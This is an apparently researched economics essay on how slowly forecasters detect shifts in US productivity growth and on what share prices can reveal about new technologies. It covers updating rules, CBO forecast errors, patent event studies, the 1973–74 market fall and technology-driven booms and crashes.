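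James Kahn and Robert Rich updated a model of trend productivity growth with every data release. It first detected the slowdown in mid-2007, but strong growth in 2009 put that result in doubt. The model did not consistently indicate a slowdown until August 2011, seven years after the date they assign to the break. By 2023 the median professional forecast of productivity growth had fallen to 1.3%, close to the average since 2006, but productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the last three quarters of that year. It is still unclear whether this was a fourth turning point.

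### A simple rule that reproduces the forecasts

Edge and colleagues wanted to know whether one procedure could explain how economists changed their minds. They assumed that measured productivity growth in any year is the trend plus a passing disturbance, and that the trend itself drifts a little each year. An observer sees only the total. The best method under these assumptions is the Kalman filter, a standard technique for extracting a signal from noisy data, which here reduces to one line:

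$$\hat g_t = \hat g_{t-1} + \lambda\,(\Delta p_t - \hat g_{t-1})$$

Here ĝ is the estimated trend, Δp is this year's measured productivity growth, and the term in brackets is the surprise. The observer moves the estimate by a fixed fraction λ of each surprise. Edge and colleagues set λ at 0.115 a year, based on an earlier estimate that James Stock and Mark Watson made from GDP data.

Suppose the estimate of trend productivity growth is 1.5% and the true trend jumps to 2.5%, with no temporary disturbances to measured growth. Each year the estimate closes 11.5% of the remaining gap, so it rises to about 1.6% after one year and 1.7% after two. It reaches 2.0%, about halfway, after six years and 2.2% after ten, and it takes 19 years to cover nine tenths of the distance. Real data also contain disturbances such as recessions. If one had held measured growth to 0.5% in the first year, the estimate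 would have fallen to about 1.4% just after the trend improved.

A larger λ would make the estimate adjust faster to a new trend, but also make it more sensitive to noise. Productivity growth in a given year typically differs from its trend by about 1.5 percentage points. With λ at 0.115, this noise alone puts the estimate off by about 0.4 points in a typical year. Raising λ to 0.22 would get the estimate halfway to a new trend in three years instead of six, but would increase the typical error from noise to about 0.5 points. The data do little to show which value is right. The 90% confidence interval for one published estimate of λ included zero, a value that would mean the trend never changes.

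Edge and colleagues applied the rule using only the figures available each January. Its estimates closely follow the survey of professional forecasters, with both dipping in 1997 and 2002 and rising in 1998, 2003 and 2004. A fraction of about 0.10 fits the survey best. Over the 1970s, the rule's estimate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, and the Council's fell from 2.8% to 1.5%.

The rule matches forecasts much less closely between those two large shifts. According to the paper's appendix, the Council expected 2.1% in 1983, when the rule gives 1.1%, and 1.8% in 1991, when the rule gives 1.0%. The Council's forecasts covered shorter periods, and a president's advisers may have reasons to be optimistic, which may explain some of the gap.

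The rule uses only past productivity figures. Its close match to economists' forecasts in the 1990s therefore suggests that whatever they knew about microchips, the internet and business investment in both had little effect on their long-run forecasts until the productivity data changed.

#### What slow learning does to interest rates

Edge and colleagues then put the rule into a standard growth model in which households choose how much to work, save and consume. In this model, a permanent rise of one percentage point in productivity growth eventually raises the real interest rate by about the same amount, because people who expect to be richer need a higher return before they will save.

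If households recognise the shift to faster productivity growth at once, long-term real bond yields rise significantly within a few years. The higher required return makes the existing capital stock too large, so investment and employment fall sharply. The late 1990s did not follow this pattern. If households instead learn at a rate of 0.115 a year, they at first mistake the faster growth for a series of one-off gains. They invest and work more, a long boom follows, and bond yields rise only gradually over the decade.

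Slow learning about productivity growth fits the late 1990s better than immediate recognition of the shift. Professional forecasters barely changed their long-run expectations of real interest rates, and yields on the new inflation-indexed Treasury bonds rose gradually. Edge and colleagues caution that government budgets and the business cycle also affected rates at the time. Their model assumes that households learn at the same pace as economists, so it gives no independent evidence that they do. They defend the assumption by arguing that each person's wages and investment returns depend on the whole economy, so households face the same puzzle as forecasters. If investors do learn this slowly, bond yields would give little warning of a shift that economists had missed.

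### The Congressional Budget Office's own record

CBO regularly publishes a report comparing its past forecasts with what happened. The latest edition, CBO (2025), also compares them with forecasts from the Administration, the Blue Chip consensus (an average of about 50 private forecasts) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The 2023 edition gives the following errors for five-year forecasts of real output growth made between 1979 and 2018, in percentage points a year.

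| Measure | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (positive means too high) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average size of error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Spread of the middle two thirds of errors | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

CBO sets ranges for its forecasts using the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so gives more weight to large misses. In February 2023 the agency forecast that the economy would grow 1.9% a year over five years, with about a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.6% and 3.1% a year. The economy would be 3% larger after five years at the bottom of that range and 16% larger at the top.

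The three forecasters tend to make similar errors. When CBO overestimated growth by a lot, the other two usually did too, so averaging their forecasts would have removed little of the error. Five-year forecasts of output growth were slightly more accurate than two-year ones (CBO's errors were 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points, respectively), since booms and recessions partly cancel over a longer span.

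CBO names changes in productivity trends as one of seven main sources of forecast error, alongside recessions, oil prices, falling interest rates, labour's falling share of income, data revisions and the pandemic. It lists the shifts of 1974, 1997 and 2006, and says the causes of such shifts become clear only several years later. The comparison with other forecasters shows that CBO is about as good as its peers, but not that any of them beats a simple extrapolation of past growth.

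### Revisions, noise and late payoffs

Forecasters in the 1990s worked from figures that were later revised a great deal. In January 1997 the official data showed productivity growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later the 1996 figure had been revised to 2.5%. In late 1999 statisticians changed how they defined and measured GDP, which added 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in 1987–94 and 0.2 points in 1995–98. Part of the jump in forecasts in early 2000 came from this change, and participants in the professional survey attributed about 0.2 points of their increase to it.

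Better data alone would not have solved the problem. When Edge and colleagues applied their rule to the revised figures, the estimate of long-run productivity growth rose from 1.7% in 1995 to only 1.9% in 2000. It rose slowly because the rule had to avoid overreacting to noise in the data.

Kahn and Rich show how noisy productivity growth is. Quarterly growth, expressed as a yearly rate, has been above 5% or below zero 43% of the time since 1947. Yearly figures vary less, but their typical deviation of 1.5 points is still about as large as the shifts in trend that forecasters are trying to detect. An average over n years has a typical error of 1.5/√n points, so a shift of 1.5 points takes four years to reach twice the typical error, a common threshold for statistical evidence. That assumes the observer knows the old trend and the date of the change, so waiting five or six years to be sure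 was not unreasonable.

A new technology can also take decades to raise productivity. Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), from the Cleveland Fed, notes that the information technology revolution began in the 1970s alongside a productivity slowdown that lasted more than 20 years.

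The historian Paul David found a precedent in electricity. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), he wrote that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, two decades after the first central power stations opened. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after firms had put a motor on each machine and redesigned their buildings around the flow of work.

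Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into the productivity J-curve described earlier. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units, and the firm moves five of them to redesigning its processes. Statisticians do not count the redesign as output, so they record a fall from 100 units to 95 and a 5% drop in productivity. If the new process later lets all 100 workers make 110 units, the statistics show a 16% rise, although the true gain is 10%. In 2021 the three economists estimated that counting hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

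Mismeasurement can explain a turning point in measured productivity growth only if the size of the error changes. As the Cleveland Fed paper points out, official figures that always understated growth by the same amount would still show shifts at the right time. The J-curve also makes it easy to excuse a disappointing technology, because measured growth is slow both when firms are making unmeasured investments in reorganisation and when they are getting nothing for their money. Telling the two apart requires direct evidence of that investment.

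### How wide a long-run forecast range should be

The assumptions behind the updating rule also imply a range for long forecasts. If σ is the typical yearly disturbance and h is the number of years in the forecast, the typical error of a forecast of average growth is roughly

$$\sqrt{\lambda\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{h} + \frac{\lambda^2}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{h\,\sigma^2}{3}}$$

The first term is uncertainty about the current trend. The second is temporary disturbances, such as the business cycle, which average out over longer horizons, and the third is future drift in the trend, which accumulates. With σ at 1.5 percentage points and λ at 0.115, the typical error is about 0.8 points for a ten-year forecast, 0.9 for fifty years and 1.1 for ninety.

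Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus found a similarly wide range with a different method in "Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth" (2018). They combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of slow movements in past growth. Their median forecast for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth one standard deviation below or above the median would multiply average income by about 2.4 or 17 by 2100. This is much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts implied.

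Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) modelled incomes in 113 countries together, using data from 1900 to 2017. Pooling the countries gave narrower forecast ranges than studying each one alone, but the hundred-year forecasts remained very uncertain. CBO's AI adjustment of 0.1 percentage points a year is about a tenth of the uncertainty that Christensen and his coauthors found, so it will take a very long time to tell from growth data whether an adjustment of that size was right.

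### Whether anyone could have noticed sooner

Forecasters might argue that slow updating was the best anyone could do with such noisy data. Kahn and Rich tested a method that uses more information. Growth theory implies that output, real pay and real consumption, each measured per hour of work, share one long-run trend, so a shift that noise hides in one series may be visible in all three together. They also assume that the economy switches between a high-growth regime of about 2.9% a year and a low-growth regime of about 1.3%, and they estimate the probability of being in each.

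Using only the data available at the time, the model's probability of high growth rose distinctly in August 1998, and by August 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with full hindsight. That was about two years after the shift and some months before professional forecasts jumped. In an earlier version of the work, Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a change in regime, so the extra series made a difference.

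However, they already knew the outcome of the period they tested, and they had designed the two-regime model after seeing both regimes. The next shift was a harder test. In November 2006, two years into the slowdown, they reported that the trend remained strong. The model had shown warning signs from mid-2005, but an upward revision to pay data removed them. Kahn and Rich (2011) report in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* that the model detected the slowdown in mid-2007, mainly because of another data revision, and that its signal wavered after strong growth in 2009. In August 2011, new revisions raised its estimated probability of low growth from about 0.4 to 0.9.

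The Cleveland Fed later credited the model with detecting both shifts within about two years. For the second shift, this claim roughly fits the model's mid-2007 reading but leaves out its wavering between 2009 and August 2011. The Cleveland Fed did acknowledge several false alarms, mostly around recessions.

Simply forecasting the long-run average might also have reduced the errors. Average productivity growth since 1948 was about 2.2% a year as of 1995 and about 2.3% as of 2004. Using that average as the forecast would have missed by about one point both times, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 points for the professionals. Two cases are weak evidence, and these averages use revised data, but the comparison suggests that forecasters gave too much weight to the most recent decade or two, even though past trends had lasted only that long.

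The defence is partly right, because nobody could have confirmed these shifts within a year. But a forecaster who watched pay and consumption, or kept forecasts closer to the long-run average, could have done somewhat better. Even the best method detected a shift only after it had happened, and none of the forecasts collected here predicted one.

### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 can show

US productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Growth has looked slightly stronger since. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, and in December BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 2.4%. It also raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020.

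Since late 2019 productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is fast only compared with the slow years before the pandemic. BLS (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision, together with growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, raised the average for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%.

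The difference between 2.3% and 1.5% is not yet strong evidence of a new trend. With yearly disturbances of 1.5 points, the difference between a twelve-year average and a nearly seven-year average has a typical error of about 0.7 points, only slightly less than the observed 0.8. The recent period also includes the pandemic, which distorted both output and hours.

*Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* applied the Kahn and Rich model to data up to the third quarter of 2024 and found a 41% probability of high growth. Weighting the two regimes, now estimated at 3.0% and 1.3%, by that probability gives a current trend of about 2.0%. The probability had been much lower until a large revision to the national accounts in September 2024. The model relies on real hourly pay, and recent pay data complicate its use. Real hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the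 share of output going to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. If AI raises output while shifting income from workers to owners of capital, pay will no longer be a sign of productivity gains, and the model may miss them.

Professional forecasters have raised their median ten-year forecast of productivity growth since 2023, and 0.2 percentage points of that rise came between early 2025 and early 2026, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). Given growth of 2.2% in 2025, the updating rule would have raised the forecast by less than 0.1 points. The forecasters may expect AI to raise productivity, or they may be reacting to the upward revisions. They left their forecast of GDP growth at 2.1%, which implies that they expect hours worked to grow more slowly.

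A jump to 10% yearly growth would be more than five times the usual yearly disturbance, so statisticians would see it within a year. AI had not produced anything like that by the third quarter of 2026. Economists cannot yet tell from the data whether the trend is 1.8% or 2.5%. If a shift began in early 2023 and economists take five to seven years to reach general agreement, as they have in the past, they would do so between 2028 and 2030.

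## What share prices can reveal about a new technology

Economists have recognised each shift in productivity growth only after years of data. Share prices change every day, and buyers have reason to care about profits decades away, so prices could in principle move long before the statistics do. Some economists believe that the American stock market's loss of almost half its value in 1973–74 was an early sign of the computer age. Whether they are right depends partly on what determines the price of a share.

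### Profits, discount rates and growth

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, paid out as dividends. Investors discount those dividends, because money received later is worth less than money received now. If D is the dividend in year t and k is the discount rate, the price is

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[D_t]}{(1+k)^t}$$

E[D] is the average of what investors think the dividend could be. The discount rate k is the real interest rate plus the risk premium on shares. If dividends grow at a constant rate g, the sum simplifies to

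$$P = \frac{D_1}{k-g}$$

Suppose a company will pay $4 next year, dividends will grow by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 2% and the risk premium is 4%. The share is worth 4/(0.06 − 0.02) = $100. If a new product raises this one company's growth to 3%, the price rises to $133.

Faster growth across the whole economy has a less certain effect on share prices, because people who expect to be richer save less, which raises the real interest rate. In the standard model, a one-point rise in growth raises the rate by one point divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. The table shows how the price of the $100 share changes if growth rises from 2% to 3% everywhere and the risk premium stays the same.

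| Elasticity | Rise in interest rate | New discount rate | New share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 8% | $80 |
| 1 | 1 point | 7% | $100 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 6.5% | $114 |

News of faster growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is below 1, because the discount rate then rises by more than growth does. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 prices rise. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, report that estimates in the literature imply values between 0.5 and 1, which would mean that good news about growth leaves the market flat or pushes it down. Some finance economists prefer values above 1, such as the 1.5 used in Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's influential 2004 model of share prices. Until economists settle this, nobody can be sure whether a rising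 market signals faster growth.

Risk premiums cause a similar problem. If investors become more nervous and the premium rises from 4% to 5%, the share in the example falls to $80 even though nobody has changed their mind about technology.

### How little of the value reaches shareholders

Share prices also depend on how much of an invention's value its makers can keep, which economists call appropriability. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001, and that customers received nearly all the rest. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

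Suppose an invention permanently saves the economy $100 million a year. The innovator earns $7 million in the first year, and its profits then fall by 20% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, which reproduces Nordhaus's result, the profits are worth $24 million today and the savings $1.1 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators keep a tiny fraction of the gains.

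The 2.2% is an average, and a firm with a strong patent can keep far more. But because the typical share is so small, modest mistakes about it have large effects on prices. Investors who expected innovators to keep 4% instead of 2% would pay twice as much for their stock, even with the same view of the technology. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2004 paper, suggests that investors made this kind of mistake about internet companies in the late 1990s.

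Shareholders do not receive everything that innovators earn. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2021), in *Left Behind*, present a model in which some of the gains go to the innovators personally, so investors miss part of them even when they own the innovating firms. Many inventions also begin in private companies, whose shares the public cannot buy.

### The market fall of 1973–74

Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argued that the market foresaw computing. In their account, share prices began to decline in the late 1960s because investors thought the old technologies had lost momentum or would give way to information technology (IT). The stock market consisted mostly of large, established firms, which tend to adapt slowly. The companies that would profit from IT had not yet gone public, and Microsoft did so only in 1986.

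*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) presents a model in which new equipment destroys the value of old equipment after a delay, but share prices fall as soon as investors see it coming. The $100 share would drop to $54 as soon as investors learned that a new technology would wipe out the company's dividends after 20 years, even though the dividends would keep growing until then.

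*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the total value of American shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for about ten years. The S&P 500, an index of large companies, traded at 19.5 times yearly earnings in December 1972 and 7.5 times two years later. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and affordable personal computers followed within two years, so investors could have known that computing was about to improve quickly. Shares in industries that relied heavily on IT fell the most. Households also saved less, as people would if they expected higher incomes, even though the fall in share prices had made them poorer.

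Later events also fit the story. Shares in small companies outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996. These facts show that new firms did better than old ones, but not that investors foresaw this in 1973. The pattern across industries is more direct evidence of foresight. However, productivity surged only after 1995, so investors would have had to look more than twenty years ahead at a time when government economists were only starting to notice that productivity growth had slowed.

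### The rival explanation from oil

Oil exporters announced an embargo in October 1973, and most of the fall in share prices came in that quarter and the following year. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva measure the fall with Tobin's q, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment. The ratio averaged about 1.06 from 1962 to 1972 and 0.55 from 1974 to 1984. No development in computing that autumn would explain such a sudden drop.

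Jovanovic rejects the oil explanation. Energy was a small part of companies' costs, and industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. Expensive oil should also have hurt current profits more than future ones, which would have raised share prices relative to the size of the economy. This last argument is weaker than the other two because the real price of energy had still not returned to its pre-1973 level twenty years later.

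Models of the oil shock give very different estimates of its effect on share prices. Wei (2000), in *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model*, assumed that firms cannot change how much energy or labour a machine needs once they have installed it. In the model, an 80% rise in energy prices, about what happened from 1973 to 1974, lowers the value of the market by only 2.2%. The effect is small because wages fall, offsetting most of the higher energy bill. If wages are held fixed, the market falls by 10%.

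Alpanda and Peralta-Alva's model produces a 24% fall in share prices, nearly half of the actual fall. Before the crisis, energy costs and shareholders' income each made up about 5.5% of corporate output, so a 50% rise in energy prices would halve shareholders' income if nothing else changed. In the model, if no energy-saving machines exist, wages and investment fall by enough to leave share prices almost unchanged. If firms can switch to such machines, they stop investing in the old ones, which lose value. Wages also fall less, so they absorb less of the cost of energy.

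The two economists find that the industries whose shares fell most in 1973–74 tended to be those that later cut energy costs most, as their theory implies. They also confirm that energy-intensive industries did not suffer the largest falls. The correlation between the fall in share prices and the later cut in energy costs is 0.276, so one explains only about 8% of the variation in the other. Another problem is that investment falls after the shock in their model but rose in reality, a rise they attribute to tax subsidies.

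The IT explanation also does not fit the investment data. In separate work, Peralta-Alva calculated that IT good enough to cause the fall in share prices would also have doubled investment, which did not happen. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott argue that government investment subsidies explain about a third of the fall in share prices, because the subsidies made new equipment cheaper than the equipment firms already owned.

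Given the timing, oil probably mattered more than Jovanovic allows, but IT may have contributed. The two explanations are similar, since in both a new technology makes old machines obsolete. Economists still disagree decades later about why the market fell, so an investor in 1974 could hardly have used the fall to predict the computer age.

### What happens when a company receives a patent

Share prices are more informative about individual inventions. Economists measure how prices respond to news with event studies, which track a share price in a short window around an announcement or other event. The largest such study of inventions, *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017), matched 1.8 million American patents granted between 1926 and 2010 to the listed companies that owned them.

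The US patent office grants patents on Tuesdays and announces them the same day. Kogan and colleagues took each company's return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtracted the return on the whole market. This removes the effect of news that affects all companies, including most changes in interest rates. By comparing how much share prices moved in weeks with and without patents, the researchers estimated that patents account for only about 1.5% of the variance of these three-day returns, and the rest is noise. They used that figure to estimate how much of each return was probably due to the patent.

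They then corrected for what investors already expected. If a patent is worth ξ dollars and investors thought it had a probability π of approval, the company's value rises on the day of approval by

$$\Delta V = (1-\pi)\,\xi$$

The patent office approved about 56% of applications in the 1990s, so investors would already have priced in $5.6 million of a $10 million patent's value, and approval would raise the company's value by only $4.4 million. Kogan and colleagues therefore multiplied each share-price response by 1/0.44, or about 2.27.

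The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, but the mean was $10.4 million because a few patents were worth far more, including one in a hundred worth over $121 million. Kogan and colleagues concede that the average looks a bit high, since inventors in a European survey valued 68% of their patents below €1 million. The average may be high partly because the method assumes no patent has a negative value, so even a fall in the share price produces a positive estimate.

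The estimated differences in value between patents are more trustworthy than the estimated average. Patents with higher estimated values later received more citations from other patents, and each extra citation was associated with a 0.1% to 3.2% higher value. To check that the method had not produced this relationship by accident, the researchers gave every patent a random date in the same year and repeated the calculation 500 times, and the relationship disappeared.

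The estimates also predict which firms will grow. A firm whose patents were worth one standard deviation more than usual had profits 4.6% higher and employment 2.5% higher after five years. When a firm's competitors had equally valuable patents, its own profits were 3.8% lower and its output 5.1% lower. When patents are valued by citations instead of share price responses, no such harm to rivals appears. These are correlations, and fast-growing firms may patent more. But the results were similar when the researchers used only the differences in research spending caused by state tax credits.

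Share prices and citations measure different things. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aircraft toilet. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth of that year's patents, but IBM's shares fell slightly and the company later stopped paying to renew it. In the same year Amazon patented the use of shopping carts to generate recommendations, and its shares rose 34% in two days.

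### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Investors can also reveal something about a technology that its makers want to keep secret. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bomb. His colleagues who knew refused to tell him. Alchian looked up which companies produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's share price had soared. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND's management made him withdraw it.

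The memo no longer exists, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs its analysis from old newspapers. The key event was probably Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954, the first American test of a bomb fuelled by a lithium compound. The table shows how prices changed that year.

| Company | Metal | January–February | March | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. | Lithium | +73% | +28% | +461% |
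| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | +10% | −5% | +64% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | | +5% | +2% | +43% |

Lithium stands out in every period. Newhard suggests that people with inside knowledge, who could legally trade on it at the time, may have caused the rise before the test. But there were public clues too. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new hydrogen bomb. Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was also growing, and the company's profits in the first half of 1954 were 95% higher than a year earlier. Investors probably combined public clues with some private information.

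The records also differ from Alchian's memory. He recalled the price climbing from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the Castle Bravo test, but it ended 1953 at $5.13 and reached $13 only three weeks after the test. Stricter statistical tests in *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) support Alchian's inference, although the results depend somewhat on the period used to define normal returns.

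Alchian's method worked because the question was narrow. He had only a short list of metals to check, and Lithium Corp. was small and specialised enough for one government contract to change its prospects. Newhard had to leave out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto because they were too big and diversified for news about a bomb to move their shares much.

Investors were right about lithium, but it is much less clear that they were right about the company's profits. Its sales rose more than fivefold between 1953 and 1956, but its profit per share rose by only about a quarter because it had issued more shares and its margins had shrunk. Newhard considers the rise in the share price reasonable in hindsight because the American nuclear stockpile grew from 1,436 warheads in 1953 to 31,255 in 1967.

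### From single firms to the whole economy

The patent and lithium studies compare firms with each other, so anything that moves all share prices together does not affect their results. A forecast for the whole economy cannot use this comparison. The market as a whole could rise or fall because of changes in growth, interest rates, risk premiums or the share of gains that listed companies keep, and its level alone does not show which of these is responsible.

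Kogan and colleagues added up their patent values into a yearly index for the United States. The index is high in the 1920s, 1960s and 1990s, which historians regard as periods of rapid technological progress. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index is associated with output 1.6% to 6.5% higher and TFP 0.6% to 3.5% higher over five years. This is the best evidence that share prices contain information about economy-wide change, but the estimates vary at least fourfold depending on the statistical specification. The method also multiplies each return by the company's market value, so some of the index's rise in the 1920s and 1990s may reflect high share prices rather than better inventions. When Kogan and colleagues adjusted for this in their study of individual firms, the effects shrank by about a third.

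The late 1990s provide a rare test of a forecast that economists based on share prices. In 1999 Greenwood and Jovanovic wrote that if the stock market predicts the future, its recent surge implied faster growth in profits, output and productivity. They were right about the direction, and their forecast came about a year before professional forecasters substantially raised their own long-run estimates.

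The stock market was a poor guide to timing. Its value began climbing in the early 1980s, more than a decade before productivity growth sped up. Share prices crashed in 2000, about five years before productivity growth slowed. In June 2000, Jovanovic predicted that the prosperity would last until the next major technology arrived, which would be around 2040 if the spacing of earlier ones held.

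## Stock market booms and crashes during technological change

The crash of 2000 resembled earlier ones. Share prices peaked relative to earnings in 1901, after a burst of new inventions, and by 1920 they had lost 70% of their real value. Most biotechnology shares lost three quarters of their value in the later 1980s. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) collects these and other examples and offers an explanation that does not require investors to have been foolish. Other economists think investors overpaid, and if they routinely do so for new technologies, a high price is weak evidence that a technology will succeed. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, the price reflects a sensible estimate, even though it often collapses later.

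### A boom and crash without mistakes

Pástor and Veronesi imagine an economy with a huge old sector, which uses the existing technology, and a tiny new sector, which uses an invention. Nobody knows how productive the invention is. Let ψ be the number of percentage points it would add to the yearly return on the economy's capital if everyone adopted it. Investors start with a best guess of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, so the invention is as likely to be worse than the old technology as better. They learn by watching the new firms' results. After eight years the old sector decides whether to switch, which costs 10% of its capital and is irreversible. It switches if the estimate of ψ is high enough:

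$$\hat\psi \ge \frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{A} + \frac{\gamma-1}{2}\,A\,\hat\sigma^2$$

Here κ is the switching cost, γ measures how much investors dislike risk, σ̂ is the uncertainty that remains after eight years, and A, about 18, is roughly the number of years the economy will enjoy the gain. With the paper's values of κ = 0.1 and γ = 4, σ̂ is about 3.5 points. The first term is then 0.6 points and the second 3.3, so the invention's estimated gain has to be 3.9 points a year, mostly to compensate for the risk that the estimate is wrong. Only about 2% of inventions reach that threshold.

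Uncertainty about growth at first makes the new firms' shares more valuable, because growth compounds. A firm with equal odds of growing by 0% or 10% a year for 20 years will on average end up 3.9 times its present size, compared with 2.7 times for a firm certain to grow by 5% a year. Investors barely mind the risk, since the new firms are a tiny part of their wealth.

As adoption becomes likely, investors demand a higher return for holding the new shares, which lowers their price. Everyone's wealth will soon depend on the invention, so the shares will pay most when people are already rich and least when the whole economy has switched to a disappointing technology. In the model, the remaining uncertainty raises the value of the new shares by about 20% if the technology stays small in scale and lowers it by about 75% if the economy adopts it.

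Good news about the invention raises expected profits, but it also raises the chance of adoption and with it the discount rate. The effect on profits is larger early on, and the effect on the discount rate is larger near the end. Pástor and Veronesi simulated the economy 50,000 times. In the runs that ended in adoption, the new firms' shares typically soared and then fell for about five years. Their beta, which measures how strongly they move with the rest of the market, doubled from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half of the period. Greater uncertainty and faster adoption both made the boom and crash larger.

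An investor in the model could not have profited by selling at the peak, because nobody knows until the end whether the invention will be among the successful 2%. Across all 50,000 runs, the shares earned the return investors expected. The boom and crash appear only when someone looks back at only the technologies that succeeded.

In the model, share prices fall because the technology is about to spread, so anyone who used them as a forecast would become pessimistic just before productivity growth sped up.

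### Tests on the internet and American railroads

Pástor and Veronesi compare the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, with the older New York and American exchanges. The NASDAQ quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, while the older exchanges had a much smaller boom and crash. The NASDAQ's beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Its volatility rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002, while volatility on the older exchanges rose from 8% to 21%. Both markets became riskier, as the model predicts. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that large-scale adoption of the internet was certain by 2002.

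The productivity data fit less well. Pástor and Veronesi point out that TFP growth averaged 1% a year in the three years to 2002 and 2.5% in the three years to 2005. But labour productivity had been accelerating since the mid-1990s, and later research dates the slowdown to about 2004. If firms adopted the internet only in 2002, most of the surge that economists attribute to information technology came before adoption.

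The American railroads were a fairer test of the model, because the internet boom had also helped inspire it. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%. Railroad beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. The network grew from 9,021 miles to 30,626 during the 1850s, and the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi in 1856. All this is consistent with adoption around 1857, but the data are limited. No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroads, and each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly observations. There was also a banking panic in 1857, though interest rates had begun to rise and shares to fall some months earlier.

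Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of British railway shares for 1843 to 1850. They found little evidence that the shares rose and fell because large-scale adoption of railways was becoming more likely.

### The case that investors overpay

Robert Shiller made the best-known argument that share prices move too much in 1981. If a price P is the best forecast of the discounted dividends P* that a share will actually pay, then P* equals P plus a forecasting error unrelated to P. It follows that

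$$\text{Var}(P^*) = \text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(\text{error}) \ge \text{Var}(P)$$

If share prices are rational forecasts of the value of future dividends, they should vary less than that value does. Shiller found that American share prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for new information about dividends to explain, but he assumed a constant discount rate. In Pástor and Veronesi's model the discount rate changes a great deal, so prices can be far more volatile than dividends even when investors make no mistakes. Excess volatility therefore cannot show whether investors priced shares rationally or made mistakes.

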